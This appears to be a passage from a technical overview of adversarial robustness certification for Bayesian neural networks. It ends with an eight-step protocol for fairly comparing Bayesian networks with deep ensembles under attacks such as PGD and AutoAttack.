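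Later work covers more kinds of Bayesian network and gives tighter bounds:

- *BNN-DP* (2023) removes a restriction in earlier methods, which required weights to stay within a limited range. A bell curve has no such limits. On Fashion-MNIST its certified lower bounds were on average 93% better than those of an earlier method.
- Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, report bounds up to 40% tighter than the previous best on benchmarks that include MNIST and CIFAR-10.

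A comparison with an ensemble needs a measure of decision robustness, which concerns the decision the model makes after combining its networks. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten and colleagues, 2023) bounds probabilistic robustness, the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior is safe against every change in the allowed set. If an allowed change can fool each of three members, but no change fools two at once, probabilistic robustness is zero even though the averaged prediction may still be safe.

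Certificates can also be wrong in practice. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested the verifier MN-BaB on networks with planted backdoors. For all but one of the backdoors, MN-BaB wrongly certified 97% robust accuracy. It stores its bounds as ordinary floating-point numbers and mostly doesn't allow for rounding error. Certified images are therefore worth attacking too, since a single success would expose a fault.

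### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison of a Bayesian network with a deep ensemble could avoid most of these problems by following these steps.

1. Train an ordinary network, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian network with the same architecture on the same images. Use adversarial training for all of them or for none, and leave out the optional FGSM images in the deep ensemble recipe unless the other models get them too.

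2. Average the same number of members in both models, for example ten. A Bayesian network with 100 members may do better than an ensemble of five simply because it is larger. Report the training time as well, since ten separate training runs may take far more computation than one variational run.

3. Use validation images to tune the models until their clean accuracies are within about a point of each other. If that isn't possible, report both accuracy under attack and the share of correctly classified images that the attack changed.

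4. Draw the Bayesian network's members once and attack that fixed model. Then test the resulting images on several fresh draws and report the average. Don't count an image as fooled because one of many draws happened to fail. If each draw has a 5% chance of an error, 20 draws produce at least one error 64% of the time.

5. Adapt the attacks to each model, but put the same effort into both. Follow the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, hold normalisation layers fixed and check for zero gradients. Run FGSM, PGD with random starts and AutoAttack, including Square Attack. Then test every attacked image on all the other models, which is a cheap way to find errors that a misleading gradient hides.

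6. Test a range of radii, including the standard one and one above 0.5, where accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing. Use at least one dataset of colour photographs besides MNIST.

7. Repeat the training at least five times per method and use the same test images throughout, preferably the full test set. Where certificates are feasible, add them. One model is provably more robust than another at a given radius only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack.

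8. For each model and radius, publish a list of which attacks fooled which images, and give the worst case over all attacks as the main result. If PGD leaves 300 of 1,000 images correct and Square Attack leaves 320, but only 250 survive both, the model's score is 25%, not 30%. The list also lets other researchers calculate the error of the difference between two models and add the results of new attacks later.
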